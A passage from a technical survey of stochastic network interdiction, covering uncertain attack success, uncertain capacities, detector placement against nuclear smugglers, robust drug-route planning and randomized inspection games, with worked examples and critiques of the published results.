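5. Otherwise find the cell that contributes most to the gap, which is the one with the largest $q_k\bigl[h(y,I^k)-g(y,I^k)\bigr]$. Split it according to whether an attack on some arc would succeed, and return to step 2.

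With one cell, step 2 is almost Wood's integer program. Sanchez and Wood (2001), in *Stochastic Network Interdiction*, a talk with the same title as the article, show that the arc constraint becomes

$$\alpha_i-\alpha_j+\beta_{ij}+p_{ij}\,y_{ij}\ge 0.$$

An attack that works half the time therefore covers only half of the difference between the two sides of a cut. The node labels $\alpha_i$ must be allowed to take fractional values. In the series example, the middle node gets the label 1/2, so the two attacks together cover the whole distance from 0 to 1.

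The table shows the first bounds for the five-arc network with two attacks that each succeed half the time. The other six pairs of arcs have lower bounds of at least 6.

| Arcs attacked | Lower bound | Expected flow | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| s→a and b→t | 4.5 | 4.75 | 6 |
| a→t and b→t | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| s→a and s→b | 5 | 5.25 | 5.5 |
| s→a and a→t | 4.5 | 5.75 | 7.5 |

Two plans tie for the lowest lower bound, 4.5. Suppose the solver returns the one that attacks s→a and b→t, which has an upper bound of 6. The algorithm splits the outcomes into two cells, according to whether an attack on s→a would succeed. The same plan still has the lowest lower bound, now 4.75, and its upper bound falls to 5. The remaining gap comes entirely from the cell in which the attack on s→a succeeds. Splitting that cell according to whether the attack on b→t succeeds lowers the upper bound to 4.75. This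 equals the lowest lower bound, so the plan is provably the best.

Splitting a cell never loosens the bounds. *A Successive Refinement for Solving Stochastic Programs with Decision-Dependent Random Capacities* (Medal and Affar, 2024) proves this for a wider class of problems, and its method chooses the arc to split on by testing which one would shrink the gap most. Both bounds are exact once every cell contains a single outcome, but the method saves time only if the bounds meet long before then.

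### Uncertain capacities and the L-shaped method

Even when an interdictor is sure its attacks will succeed, it may be unsure of the network. Cormican imagines three agencies that estimate the amount of cocaine that traffickers fly from Jamaica to Nassau each month. One estimates 10 kg, another 20 kg, and the third thinks nobody uses the route. An analyst who trusts the agencies to different degrees might give their estimates probabilities of 0.35, 0.40 and 0.25.

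Each estimate defines a scenario, which is a complete set of arc capacities with a probability attached. In the thesis's earlier example, the other legs of the Jamaica route carry 20 kg and the Nicaragua route carries 10 kg. The Jamaica route now carries 11.5 kg on average, so it is still the one to block, but the difference between the routes has fallen from 10 kg to 1.5 kg. Moving 0.15 of probability from the second agency to the third would reverse the choice. Since these probabilities only reflect the analyst's confidence in each source, such a small difference isn't a good enough basis for deciding where the patrols go.

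For a general network, the integer program contains one copy of the cut for each scenario $v$, and all the copies share the same attacks:

$$\min\;\sum_v q_v\sum u_{ijv}\,\beta_{ijv}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \alpha_{iv}-\alpha_{jv}+\beta_{ijv}+y_{ij}\ge 0\ \text{ for every arc and scenario},$$

together with the budget and the usual source and sink labels. Here $q_v$ is the probability of the scenario. The smallest cut can lie in a different place in each scenario, but the interdictor has to choose its attacks before learning which scenario is true.

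The program grows with every scenario. The L-shaped method, which Richard Van Slyke and Roger Wets published in 1969, applies Benders decomposition to problems of this kind, with a separate maximum-flow calculation for each scenario. In each round it averages these flows, weighted by the scenarios' probabilities, and adds one constraint to the master problem:

$$z\;\ge\;\sum_v q_v\Bigl(x^k_{ts,v}-\sum x^k_{ij,v}\,y_{ij}\Bigr).$$

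A round with five scenarios therefore needs five maximum-flow calculations but only one difficult integer program. The sequential-approximation algorithm uses the same method in step 2, with cells in place of scenarios.

The thesis's version of the method begins with a maximum flow at average capacities. This gives a valid upper bound, but the method also wrongly turns the flow into the first constraint of the master problem, which can push the lower bound above the true value. For example, if two arcs in series have capacities of 10 and 0 in one scenario and 0 and 10 in another, equally likely scenario, the average capacities allow a flow of 5, although nothing can get through in either scenario. Starting with a maximum flow from each scenario avoids the error.

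### Results from the 1990s

Cormican tested both methods on grid networks. In the runs with uncertain attacks, each attack succeeded half the time.

| Uncertainty | Network | Attacks | Method | Rounds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success of attacks | 100 nodes, 180 arcs | 3 | Sequential approximation | 8 | 24 s |
| Success of attacks | 100 nodes, 180 arcs | 6 | Sequential approximation | 31 | 24 min 35 s |
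| Capacities, five scenarios | 900 nodes, 1,740 arcs | 3 | L-shaped | 13 | 2 min 57 s |
| Capacities, five scenarios | 900 nodes, 1,740 arcs | 3 | Integer program solved directly | – | unfinished after 47 min |

The times for uncertain capacities are solver times on a 60 MHz personal computer; the elapsed time for the L-shaped run was just over 17 minutes. The runs with uncertain attacks used a faster IBM workstation. Ordinary Benders decomposition had solved the same 100-node network with six attacks that were certain to succeed in 4.6 seconds on the personal computer, so the problem with uncertain attacks took several hundred times longer to solve, even on the faster workstation. The 1998 article reports success on networks of about the same size, with over 100 nodes and 80 attackable arcs.

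The extra work of allowing for failed attacks changed the plans only slightly. With either three or six attacks, the best plan differed by one arc from the best plan for attacks that never fail.

### Planning on average capacities

An interdictor who replaces each uncertain capacity with its average and solves the ordinary problem minimises the upper bound on the expected flow, not the expected flow itself. In the series example, the average-capacity model gives a flow of 5 whether the interdictor attacks one arc or both, so the second attack appears to have no benefit. On the five-arc network, the model's solution is to attack the arcs into t, with a flow of 5. The plan that leaves an expected flow of 4.75 is rejected because its upper bound is 6.

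Minimising the lower bound alone is no safer, because it could select s→a and a→t. That pair ties for the smallest lower bound, at 4.5, but actually leaves 5.75.

The error can grow with the number of attacks. If the interdictor attacks three arcs in series, each with an even chance of success, the expected flow is 1.25, but the average-capacity model still predicts 5. Cormican reported the same trend in the 100-node network, though one of his figures looks wrong. For three attacks, he compared a predicted flow of 165 with a true expected flow of 162.5. For six, he compared 180 with 130. The lowest predicted flow can't rise from 165 to 180, because an interdictor with six attacks could make just the three that leave 165. The error for three attacks is less than 2 percent, and the thesis has no sound measurement of how large the error gets.

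### Too many outcomes

With 84 attackable arcs there are $2^{84}$ possible scenarios, or about $2\times10^{25}$. If all 180 arcs had two possible capacities each, there would be about $10^{54}$. The L-shaped method requires a list of every scenario, and there are far too many to list.

A plan with six attacks is easy to evaluate because there are only 64 possible combinations of success and failure. Sanchez and Wood note that when there are many attacks, even computing the expected flow for one fixed plan is #P-complete. This means it is as hard as counting all the solutions of an NP problem, which is usually much harder than finding one.

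Their remedy is to use the bounds to rule out plans before evaluating any in detail. They find a good plan and calculate its upper bound, then list every plan whose lower bound doesn't exceed it. No other plan can be better. On the five-arc network, attacking the arcs into t has an upper bound of 5, which leaves only the four plans in the table, and checking four outcomes for each identifies the best. When there are too many outcomes to check, they simulate a random sample and discard the plans that do clearly worse. In a test with attacks that succeed 90 percent of the time and 100 samples per plan, the remaining plans were within 2 percent of the optimum, with 95 percent confidence.

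*Reformulation and Sampling to Solve a Stochastic Network Interdiction Problem* (2006) also uses samples, but puts the sampled outcomes into one integer program and solves it by decomposition on many computers at once. Sampling keeps the problem to a manageable size, but the solution is no longer certain to be optimal.

Other researchers keep every outcome but group those that lead to the same result. *Scenario Aggregation using Binary Decision Diagrams for Stochastic Programs with Endogenous Uncertainty* (2017) applies this to test networks from the 1998 article. One has 38 nodes and 24 attackable arcs, so there are almost 17 million outcomes, but they produce only 10 different maximum flows. The resulting integer program has 1,771 constraints and works for any budget and any success probabilities. A second network is nearly the same size, with 37 nodes and 22 attackable arcs, but its program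 needs 22,867 constraints. Commercial solvers had more trouble with these programs than expected. Tezcan and Maass also group outcomes, using a tree that branches on whether each arc survives.

Medal and Affar returned to splitting and made the problem harder by letting the interdictor spend several units of effort on the same arc. If it spends $\ell$ units on an arc, the attack succeeds with probability $\ell/(\ell+a)$, where $a$ measures how well protected the arc is. With $a=1$, the probability is 1/2 for one unit, 2/3 for two and 3/4 for three. *A Successive Refinement Algorithm for Tri-Level Stochastic Defender-Attacker Problems* (2024) also lets the chance of destroying an arc depend on the number of attacks on it.

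Medal and Affar's method took 2 seconds on average on 25-node grids with 90 arcs, a small budget and a limited number of protected arcs, while a solver that had to handle every outcome took 146 seconds. They also tested the method on five networks in which all the attackable arcs were protected and each full-strength attack could be divided into three levels. With a budget for three full-strength attacks, it solved all five in about an hour and a half on average. With a budget for four, it solved none within two hours.

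However, these may not be the times needed to prove a plan optimal. The program printed in the paper minimises the flow at average capacities and labels the result a lower bound. The result is a lower bound in the paper's general model, where the second stage minimises a cost, but it is an upper bound for a maximum flow. If run as printed on the five-arc network, the algorithm would choose the arcs into t, compute both bounds as 5, and stop without finding the better plan.

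### Failures that are not independent

Cormican's algorithm calculates the probability of a cell by multiplying the probabilities for the separate arcs. This is correct only if the attacks succeed or fail independently. They are not independent if, for example, fog can ground every aircraft on the same night or one informer can give away several patrols.

In the series example, each attack succeeds half the time. If the attacks always succeed or fail together, the expected flow is 5, twice the figure for independent attacks. If one attack succeeds exactly when the other fails, the expected flow is 0. These two values equal the first pair of Jensen bounds. The true value lies within those bounds however the attacks are related, because the bounds use only each attack's own probability of success. Splitting requires more information, because learning that one attack failed may change the probabilities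 for the others.

Medal and Affar suggest modelling the shared cause directly. Suppose good and bad weather are equally likely, and an attack succeeds with probability 0.8 in good weather and 0.2 in bad. Each attack still succeeds half the time overall. If the attacks are independent once the weather is known, the expected flow in the series example is 0.4 in good weather and 6.4 in bad, for an average of 3.4. A planner who assumed full independence would expect 2.5 and overestimate how much the second attack reduces the flow.

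Sanchez and Wood's simulation method works unchanged when attack failures are related, since it only requires generating the random outcomes. Capacity scenarios can also represent related failures, because each scenario fixes all the capacities together. In either case the analyst has to estimate how the failures are related, and records of how often each kind of attack succeeds don't contain that information.

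## Planning when the network or the smuggler's route is unknown

In the last section, the interdictor knew where the goods would start and finish. Police looking for smugglers often don't know this, and they may not know which routes the smugglers can use either. A 2002 workshop on interdiction with this kind of uncertainty, held at the University of California, Davis, led to the book *Network Interdiction and Stochastic Integer Programming* (Woodruff, 2003), which opens with four chapters on interdiction. Two of them describe what the interdictor doesn't know as a list of possibilities, each with a probability. The other two assume a known network and deal with near-optimal plans.

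### Radiation detectors against a nuclear smuggler

In the first chapter, Feng Pan, William Charlton and David Morton ask where to install radiation detectors to catch someone smuggling nuclear material. According to Morton's abstract in UC Davis' programme for the workshop, *Network Interdiction and Stochastic Integer Programming* (2002), the US Department of Energy was helping customs officials in Russia and other former Soviet states to stop nuclear smuggling, and the model was meant to help the department choose sites for the detectors.

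The interdictor installs the detectors first, knowing only the probability of each possible origin and destination. The smuggler then sees where the detectors are and takes the route with the best chance of escaping detection. *New solution approaches for the maximum-reliability stochastic network interdiction problem* (2017) states the model compactly. Let $r_a$ be the probability that the smuggler crosses arc $a$ undetected when it has no detector, and let $q_a<r_a$ be the probability when it has one. If $y_a=1$ for arcs with detectors and the arcs are independent, the probability of evading detection along a path $P$ is

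$$\prod_{a\in P} r_a^{\,1-y_a}\,q_a^{\,y_a}.$$

The exponents select $r_a$ or $q_a$, depending on whether arc $a$ has a detector. On a path of three arcs with $r_a=0.9$ each, the smuggler evades detection with probability 0.729. If a detector on one arc lowers that arc's probability to 0.3, the probability for the whole path falls to 0.243.

Let $p_\omega$ be the probability of the origin-destination pair $\omega$. The interdictor solves

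$$\min_y\;\sum_\omega p_\omega\;\max_{P\text{ joins }\omega}\;\prod_{a\in P} r_a^{\,1-y_a}\,q_a^{\,y_a}$$

within its budget. The game is still zero-sum, with the evasion probability in place of the flow.

The smuggler's best path is easy to find because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The safest path is then the shortest one when each arc has length $-\log r_a$, or $-\log q_a$ with a detector. If the interdictor knew the pair, it could use the shortest-path program from the section on integer programs. With several possible pairs, it has to average the evasion probabilities themselves, and it can't do this by averaging path lengths because the logarithm of an average isn't the average of the logarithms.

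Pan's dissertation, also called *Stochastic network interdiction*, shows that the model becomes simpler when detectors can go only at one country's border checkpoints. The analyst can then work out each possible smuggler's best route to and from every checkpoint in advance, leaving only a table of evasion probabilities, like this one for three checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Smuggler from the north | Smuggler from the south |
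|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Suppose the smuggler comes from the north with probability 0.6, and detectors never miss. With no detectors, the overall evasion probability is 0.72. The best location for a single detector is C, which makes the southern smuggler switch to B and reduces the evasion probability to 0.60. The best locations for two detectors are A and B, which reduce it to 0.36. A detector at A alone achieves little because the northern smuggler can switch to B.

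This interaction makes the problem hard. Nehme (2009), in *Two-Person Games for Stochastic Network Interdiction*, reports that it is NP-complete even when detectors can be placed only at one country's border. To see why, suppose all possible smugglers are equally likely and each has two equally good checkpoints to choose from. The interdictor can stop a smuggler only by guarding both. If each checkpoint is a node and each smuggler is a link between two nodes, the interdictor is looking for the $k$ nodes with the most links among them, which is the densest k-subgraph problem mentioned earlier.

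An interdictor who learned the smuggler's origin and destination before placing detectors would have an easier problem. Averaging the results over all the pairs gives the "wait-and-see" bound, which no plan made in advance can beat. In the example with two detectors, the interdictor would guard A and B against the northern smuggler and B and C against the southern one, for an average of 0.16. The best advance plan leaves 0.36, so the bound is loose here. But Nehme could compute the bound in polynomial time when the detectors were limited to the borders of the origin and destination countries, and used it in search algorithms that were much faster than solving the integer program directly. One test case had 136 road crossings into the continental United States.

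Pan and Morton improved the L-shaped method for this problem with a constraint they call a step inequality. If $v$ is the northern smuggler's evasion probability in the example, such a constraint reads

$$v\;\ge\;0.8-0.1\,y_A-0.5\,y_B-0.2\,y_C.$$

The step inequality starts with the smuggler's best checkpoint and subtracts the drop to the next best one at each step. To get a first bound, a solver allows fractions of a detector. With half a detector at A and half at B, the separate constraints $v\ge0.8(1-y_A)$, $v\ge0.7(1-y_B)$ and $v\ge0.2(1-y_C)$ give a bound of 0.4, while the step inequality gives 0.5.

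Later models treat more of the smuggler's situation as uncertain. Nehme adds uncertainty about the type and mass of the material and how well the smuggler has shielded it. *Network deployment of radiation detectors with physics‐based detection probability calculations* estimates detection probabilities by simulating how radiation passes through shielding and cargo, and also allows for uncertainty about how the smuggler picks a route.

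*Interdiction of a Markovian Evader* (2010) models an evader who moves partly at random, with probabilities that depend on the current location. The interdictor then chooses the arcs that give the best average chance of catching the evader. This model may describe a badly informed smuggler better than a zero-sum model does, but it lacks the zero-sum model's worst-case guarantee, so a smuggler who finds the safest route may escape more often than it predicts.

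UT News' *improving detection of nuclear smuggling goal of computer model of mechanical engineers* (2007) reports that Los Alamos National Laboratory had used the basic model for four years to guide decisions about detector sites in Russia. The report comes from the university where Morton worked, and it is not evidence that the chosen sites caught more smugglers.

### Near-optimal plans

A minimum cut stops all flow with the fewest resources, but a commander may prefer a plan that uses slightly more and puts fewer aircrews at risk or causes less collateral damage. In *Enumerating Near-Min s-t Cuts*, Balcioglu and Wood (2003) list every cut that needs at most $1+\varepsilon$ times the minimum resources, so that the commander can compare them on other grounds.

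The algorithm starts with a minimum cut. Any other cut worth considering must leave out at least one of the minimum cut's arcs, so the algorithm looks for the cheapest cut without the first arc, then the cheapest with the first arc but without the second, and so on. It repeats this for each new cut and abandons a branch once the cheapest cut there costs more than the limit. It excludes an arc by setting its removal cost to infinity, and forces in an arc from $u$ to $v$ by treating $u$ as an extra source and $v$ as an extra sink. Each search then takes one maximum-flow calculation.

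If every arc in the five-arc network costs 1 to remove, three cuts tie for the minimum cost of 2. A 50 percent tolerance adds the fourth cut, which costs 3. The list grows very quickly in larger networks. These are the results for a 30-by-30 grid with equal removal costs, on a 733 MHz computer.

| Tolerance | Cuts found | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 0.1 s |
| 5% | 1,653 | 12 s |
| 10% | 924,723 | 76 min |
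| 15% | 13,465,371 | almost 13 hours |

Nobody can compare 13 million plans by hand, so the method is useful only with a small tolerance or a computer that can score the secondary criteria. The evidence for grids with unequal removal costs is weak, because the chapter's table of near-minimum cuts for those grids largely repeats the figures for equal costs, and its minimum costs contradict those in another table.

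The chapter by Carl Burch, Cynthia Phillips and four co-authors presents the approximation method mentioned earlier. Phillips stated its guarantee in the UC Davis programme. For any $\varepsilon>0$, the method quickly finds one of two kinds of plan, but the planner can't choose which. The first kind is within budget and leaves at most $1+1/\varepsilon$ times the smallest possible flow. The second needs up to $1+\varepsilon$ times the budget but leaves no more flow than the best plan within budget.

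As Gupta and colleagues explain, the method first allows fractional attacks and then finds two whole-number plans that average out to the fractional answer. In the earlier network, the surviving flow is 6 with no attacks, 5 with one and 0 with two. With a budget of one attack, the fractional answer is a flow of 3, the average of the flows with no attacks and with two. With $\varepsilon=1$, either of those plans satisfies the guarantee, although the best plan within the budget makes one attack. The method suits a planner whose budget is negotiable, since it may show what a somewhat larger budget would achieve.

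### Expected value, threshold or worst case

*Interdicting Stochastic Networks with Binary Interdiction Effort* (Hemmecke, Schultz and Woodruff, 2003) considers an interdictor who is unsure of the network's structure, as may happen with computer, terrorist and drug networks. The interdictor lists several conjectured configurations and gives each a probability. It then maximises either the expected length of the user's shortest path or the probability that this length passes a threshold.

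Both objectives fit the shortest-path program from earlier, with one copy of the node labels $\pi$ for each configuration $v$ and the same attacks $y$ in every copy:

$$\pi_{jv}-\pi_{iv}\le c_{ijv}+d_{ijv}\,y_{ij},\qquad \pi_{sv}=0.$$

If $q_v$ is the probability of configuration $v$, the expected shortest-path length is $\sum q_v\pi_{tv}$. To maximise the probability that the shortest path is at least $T$ long, the modeller adds a variable $z_v\in\{0,1\}$ and the constraint $\pi_{tv}\ge T z_v$ for each configuration, and maximises $\sum q_v z_v$. The constraint allows $z_v=1$ only if the attacks make the shortest path in configuration $v$ at least $T$ long.

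A threshold makes sense when arriving late is as bad as never arriving, as with a supply convoy that arrives after the battle. In the extreme case, the interdictor wants to cut the user off completely, so travel times don't matter. Hemmecke and colleagues give a special formulation for this case.

The threshold version is hard for solvers because $z_v$ can jump from 0 to 1 after a tiny change in the plan. In *A decomposition algorithm applied to planning the interdiction of stochastic networks*, Held, Hemmecke and Woodruff (2005) found that scenario decomposition worked well on it. This method splits the program into a smaller problem for each configuration and coordinates them through their shared attack plan. *Heuristics for multi-stage interdiction of stochastic networks* (2005) lets the interdictor attack again after the user has operated the damaged network. *A decomposition approach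 for stochastic shortest-path network interdiction with goal threshold* addresses the reverse problem of finding the cheapest plan that pushes the path past the threshold when attacks may fail.

A planner can also ignore the probabilities and prepare for the worst configuration. Each of the three objectives can favour a different plan. For example, suppose traffickers use three separate routes, and the police can block one and have three conjectures about how much each route can carry.

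| Conjecture | Probability | Route A | Route B | Route C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 6 | 14 | 6 |

The traffickers send as much as they can along the two open routes.

| Blocked route | Flow under 1 | Flow under 2 | Flow under 3 | Expected flow | Chance of 8 or less | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 20 | 9.2 | 30% | 20 |
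| B | 10 | 14 | 12 | 11.4 | 0% | 14 |
| C | 8 | 14 | 20 | 11.0 | 60% | 20 |

Police block A if they want to minimise the expected flow, C if they want the best chance of keeping the flow to 8 or less, and B if they want to prepare for the worst case.

Expected flow is the natural measure to use when each unit does the same harm and the police will face many such decisions, so that good and bad results even out. The probabilities must be reasonable but need not be exact. In this example, A remains the best choice unless conjecture 1 is more than five times as likely as conjecture 2, or conjecture 3 is more than 1.25 times as likely as conjecture 2.

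The threshold objective needs a threshold with a real-world meaning, because the best choice depends on it. If the limit is 10 instead of 8, blocking A has the best chance of success, at 90 percent. If it is 14, blocking B is certain to succeed. This objective also ignores how far the flow exceeds the limit, so with a limit of 8, a flow of 20 counts the same as a flow of 9.

Preparing for the worst case requires no probabilities, but the choice of plan can depend on a single configuration on the list. If the police drop conjecture 3, which they consider unlikely, blocking A has the best worst case, at 10. An analyst who uses this objective should be able to defend every configuration on the list, especially the one that determines the plan.

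### Cautious and bold interdictors

Conditional value at risk, the average result over a chosen share of the worst outcomes, is a compromise between the average and the worst case. In the example, the figures for the worst 40 percent are 12.5 for blocking A, 13.5 for B and 15.5 for C, so a mildly cautious police force still blocks A. For the worst 20 percent, they are 15, 14 and 17, so a more cautious force blocks B.

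Sadana and Delage (2020), in *The value of randomized strategies in distributionally robust risk averse network interdiction*, model an interdictor who doesn't trust any single probability distribution for the arc capacities. The interdictor considers a range of distributions and minimises the conditional value at risk under the worst of them. A parameter controls how pessimistic the range is. The interdictor may also choose its plan at random.

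Park and Bansal (2024), in *Stackelberg Games with k-Submodular Function under Distributional Risk-Receptiveness and Robustness*, warn that a defender who expects cautious attackers may be unprepared for a bold one. They therefore solve the attacker's problem twice, once under the worst probability distribution for the attacker and once under the best.

If the interdictors in the example know nothing about the probabilities, cautious ones block B, which guarantees a flow of at most 14, while bold ones block A in the hope of a flow of 4. With known probabilities, the best expected flow is 9.2, which necessarily lies between these two figures. The range narrows as the interdictors learn more about the probabilities. Park and Bansal ran their tests on sensor placement and on choosing data features for a cancer classifier, so their results don't show how wide the range would be on a real transport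 network.

### Drug routes that nobody has mapped

Producing a credible list of conjectures for a real smuggling network is hard. Gupta and colleagues attempted it in June 2026 for cocaine moving through Central America. The available data come from successful interdictions, are incomplete, and give only regional totals. Nobody observes the links between places, their capacities or the amounts on each route, and many networks could produce the same totals.

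The researchers started with a published network of 156 locations and 1,006 links from Colombia to Mexico. They considered the locations reasonably well supported but found little justification for the links. A second dataset gave trafficking volumes for 22 regions, and they estimated the missing volumes for about as many others, mostly by averaging those of neighbouring regions.

They then generated possible networks in four steps.

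1. Remove links longer than a limit between 500 and 2,000 km, and put some back at random, with shorter ones more likely to return.
2. Add links between nearby places until every place can receive goods from the source and send them on to the sink.
3. Give every link a small minimum flow, with some random variation.
4. Use a linear program to find flows on all the links that come as close as possible to the regional totals, and treat these flows as the capacities.

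Running this with different settings produced 2,560 networks. The researchers kept the 230 whose flows differed from the recorded regional volumes by no more than 50 percent on average. This tolerance is generous, but a stricter one would have left fewer networks to plan for.

The robust plan removes the same set of locations from all 230 networks, chosen to minimise the largest flow that survives in any of them. The integer program contains a copy of the cut for each network and has about 574,000 variables and 1.08 million constraints. The researchers had no reliable cost data, so they assumed that every location costs the same to remove.

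The first few removals reduced the flow sharply in the simulated networks, and further removals had less effect. With small budgets, the best plans for different networks often had few locations in common. The robust plan still did well with small budgets, and the share of the flow it left was within the range left by plans optimised for each network. With large budgets, it did worse than those plans. Some locations recurred in the plans across networks and budgets, and these are probably the most useful result for an agency deciding where to start.

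The choice of networks mattered most when only a few locations could be removed. With five removals, plans based on networks chosen with a looser filter gave visibly different results from plans based on the 230 networks. With 110 removals the difference was small, but no agency is likely to shut down 110 of 156 locations.

The size of the reductions is less certain than the overall pattern. The capacities equal the estimated flows, so every link is full before the attack and traffickers can't move extra goods onto the links that survive. Real traffickers probably could, so the model may exaggerate what the plans achieve. The two-way cut constraints discussed earlier have the opposite effect, because they overstate the surviving flow. The program also minimises the largest surviving amount rather than the largest surviving share, so the networks with the heaviest traffic can dominate the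 plan.

Gupta and colleagues leave it to future work to compare their method with simpler ones, including a plan based on a single network. Until someone does, an agency can't tell how much it would gain from simulating thousands of networks instead of planning for its best guess.

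## Choosing between a fixed plan and a random one

All the plans so far attack a fixed set of arcs. That usually suits an air force, because a destroyed bridge stays down for weeks and everyone can see it. Police, however, can move a checkpoint every day. Smugglers who watch the roads for a few months will learn how often each road has a checkpoint, but not which road has one today.

Randomising can help the interdictor if the user knows only the probabilities, but it gains nothing if the user sees the actual plan. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare both cases in *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks*, where a defender places sensors on a network and an intruder picks a route. An intruder who doesn't know which sensors are in use has to pick one route that takes into account all the plans the defender might have drawn.

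*Network Security Games with Probabilistic Evasion* (2017) gives the usual reason for assuming that the evader knows the probabilities but not the outcome of the random choice. An evader can study past checkpoints and choose the day of the attempt, but can't know where the checkpoints will be that day. The assumption fails if drivers can see a checkpoint from a distance and turn off, or if someone at the police station phones to warn them.

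### One inspector and one smuggler

*Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction* (Washburn and Wood, 1995) studies the simplest game of this kind, with drug routes in Latin America and the Caribbean in mind. A smuggler picks a path from source to sink, and an inspector picks one arc to watch. If the smuggler crosses the watched arc from $i$ to $j$, the inspector detects him with probability $p_{ij}$. The smuggler minimises the chance of detection and the inspector maximises it, so the game is zero-sum.

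Suppose the inspector watches each arc with probability $\pi_{ij}$. The inspector is in only one place at a time, so the chance of detection on a path $P$ is a simple sum:

$$\sum_{(i,j)\in P} p_{ij}\,\pi_{ij}.$$

A network can have far too many paths to list, but a maximum-flow calculation solves the game without listing them. Each arc is given capacity $1/p_{ij}$, so arcs where detection is unlikely have large capacities. If the maximum flow is $V$, the chance of detection when both sides play optimally is $1/V$. Each side can guarantee this value whatever the other does.

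The inspector takes a minimum cut, which has capacity $V$, and watches each of its arcs with probability $(1/p_{ij})/V$. These probabilities add up to 1. Every path crosses the cut at least once, and at each crossing the chance of detection is

$$p_{ij}\times\frac{1/p_{ij}}{V}=\frac1V.$$

No path is therefore safer than $1/V$.

The smuggler takes a maximum flow, splits it into paths, and chooses each path with probability equal to its share of the flow. The chance that he crosses a given arc is then at most $(1/p_{ij})/V$. The chance of detection is at most $p_{ij}$ times this, which is again $1/V$, whichever arc the inspector watches.

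Suppose there are two separate routes, with detection probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25 when watched. Their capacities are 2 and 4, so the maximum flow is 6. The inspector watches the first route with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3, and detects the smuggler with probability 1/6 on either route.

The inspector has to spend more time at the less effective checkpoint to make up for its poor detection. If the inspector divided the time equally, the smuggler would take the second route, where the chance of detection would be only 1/8.

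In the five-arc network from earlier sections, let the detection probabilities be 1/7 on s→a, 1/4 on s→b, 1/3 on a→b and 1/5 on each arc into t. Their reciprocals are the capacities used before: 7, 4, 3, 5 and 5. The minimum cut consists of the two arcs into t and has capacity 10. The inspector should watch each of these arcs half the time, which gives a detection probability of 1/10. Attacking the minimum cut is therefore optimal for an inspector who can move between arcs, although it was a mistake for an interdictor who could permanently remove only one.

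Wollmer had found the inspector's strategy in 1968 by a different argument. He started with no patrol anywhere and added small amounts of patrol probability wherever they most reduced the infiltrator's best chance of getting through. The best place to add them is a minimum cut in the network with capacities $1/p_{ij}$, and this stays true until the whole patrol has been assigned. The last step of his printed procedure sets the probabilities to $p_{ij}/V$, which must be a slip. His derivation leads to $(1/p_{ij})/V$, and in the two-route example the printed formula gives probabilities that add up to only 1/8 instead of 1.

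Wollmer also explained how to calculate the detection probability $p$. If a patrol has a 0.8 chance of arriving before the infiltrator, a 0.9 chance of then noticing him and a 0.7 chance of winning the fight, $p$ is the product, 0.504. For several patrols, he offered only an approximate method. Washburn and Wood later extended the game to several inspectors or evaders and to unknown origins and destinations.

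The same mathematics applies when the aim is to protect the person choosing the route. In Calinescu, Kapoor and colleagues' *Adversary Games in Secure/Reliable Network Routing*, an attacker breaks into links of a communications network while the network's designer chooses routes at random to avoid the attacker.

### Why the probabilities need not be secret

In the inspection game, the police lose nothing by publishing their probabilities. A smuggler who knows that they watch the two routes 1/3 and 2/3 of the time still faces a 1/6 chance of detection on either route. This holds in every zero-sum game with finitely many plans and responses, by the minimax theorem that John von Neumann proved in 1928.

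The theorem follows from linear-programming duality. Let $h(y,x)$ again be the harm when the interdictor carries out plan $y$ and the user responds with $x$. An interdictor whose probabilities $\alpha_y$ are public wants to limit the harm from the user's best response, so it solves

$$\min_{\alpha,v}\;v\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_y\alpha_y\,h(y,x)\le v\ \text{ for every }x,\qquad\sum_y\alpha_y=1,\quad\alpha_y\ge0.$$

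Now suppose instead that the user's probabilities $\beta_x$ are public and the interdictor responds to them. The user solves

$$\max_{\beta,w}\;w\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_x\beta_x\,h(y,x)\ge w\ \text{ for every }y,\qquad\sum_x\beta_x=1,\quad\beta_x\ge0.$$

Each program is the dual of the other, so they have the same optimal value. If neither side's probabilities are public, the interdictor can still use its $\alpha$ to keep the expected harm from exceeding that value, and the user can still use its $\beta$ to keep it from falling below. So the value is the same in all three cases.

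An analyst with a zero-sum model therefore doesn't need to know how closely the smugglers have been watching. *Network Inspection Using Heterogeneous Sensors for Detecting Strategic Attacks* (2023) uses this to apply a simultaneous-move model to an attacker who has already observed the inspection strategy. The same reasoning applies to *Inspection Game with Location-Specific Detection Capabilities* (2024), where both sides also move simultaneously and each detector's chance of spotting an attack depends on its location.

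The user's behaviour may still differ. A smuggler who knows how likely the police are to check each route can take the same one every day, as long as it is one of the safest, but a smuggler whose own habits are public has to vary his route. If all the traffic uses one route, that doesn't mean the police have chosen the wrong probabilities. If they move all the checkpoints there, smugglers can switch to the other route.

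The theorem requires opposite payoffs. In the earlier example of a smuggler with three routes of different costs, the police did better by announcing their probabilities.

### How much randomising can gain against a flow

Unlike a smuggler with one package, a supplier may split a large flow over many paths. *On the power of randomization in network interdiction* (Bertsimas, Nasrabadi and Orlin, 2013) studies an interdictor who removes $\Gamma$ arcs chosen at random. The network's user knows the probabilities but not which arcs will be removed, and has to plan the flow in advance. The outcome depends on what the user can change after the attack, so the paper uses two models.

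In the arc-based model, the user books an amount on each arc. After the attack, the user can reroute goods, but no surviving arc can carry more than its booked amount. In the path-based model, each shipment keeps to its path and is lost if the interdictor removes any arc on that path.

One of their examples, with round numbers, shows the difference. Goods reach a depot by one road that carries 180 tonnes a day and by 120 tracks that each carry 1 tonne a day. They then cross any of three bridges, each with unlimited capacity. The interdictor can close any two of these links.

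| What the user can do | Best plan for the interdictor | Expected flow |
|---|---|---|
| See the closed links, then choose a flow | Close the road and one track | 119 |
| Reroute within the booked amounts | Close two of the three bridges at random | 100 |
| Nothing after the shipments leave | Close the road and one bridge at random | 80 |

If the user sees the damage before choosing a route, closing two bridges is pointless because everything can cross the third. If the user has to book in advance, it can book at most 300 tonnes across the three bridges, and on average a third of that gets through. If each shipment keeps to its path, closing the road stops everything sent by road, and closing a random bridge stops a third of the 120 tonnes coming from the tracks.

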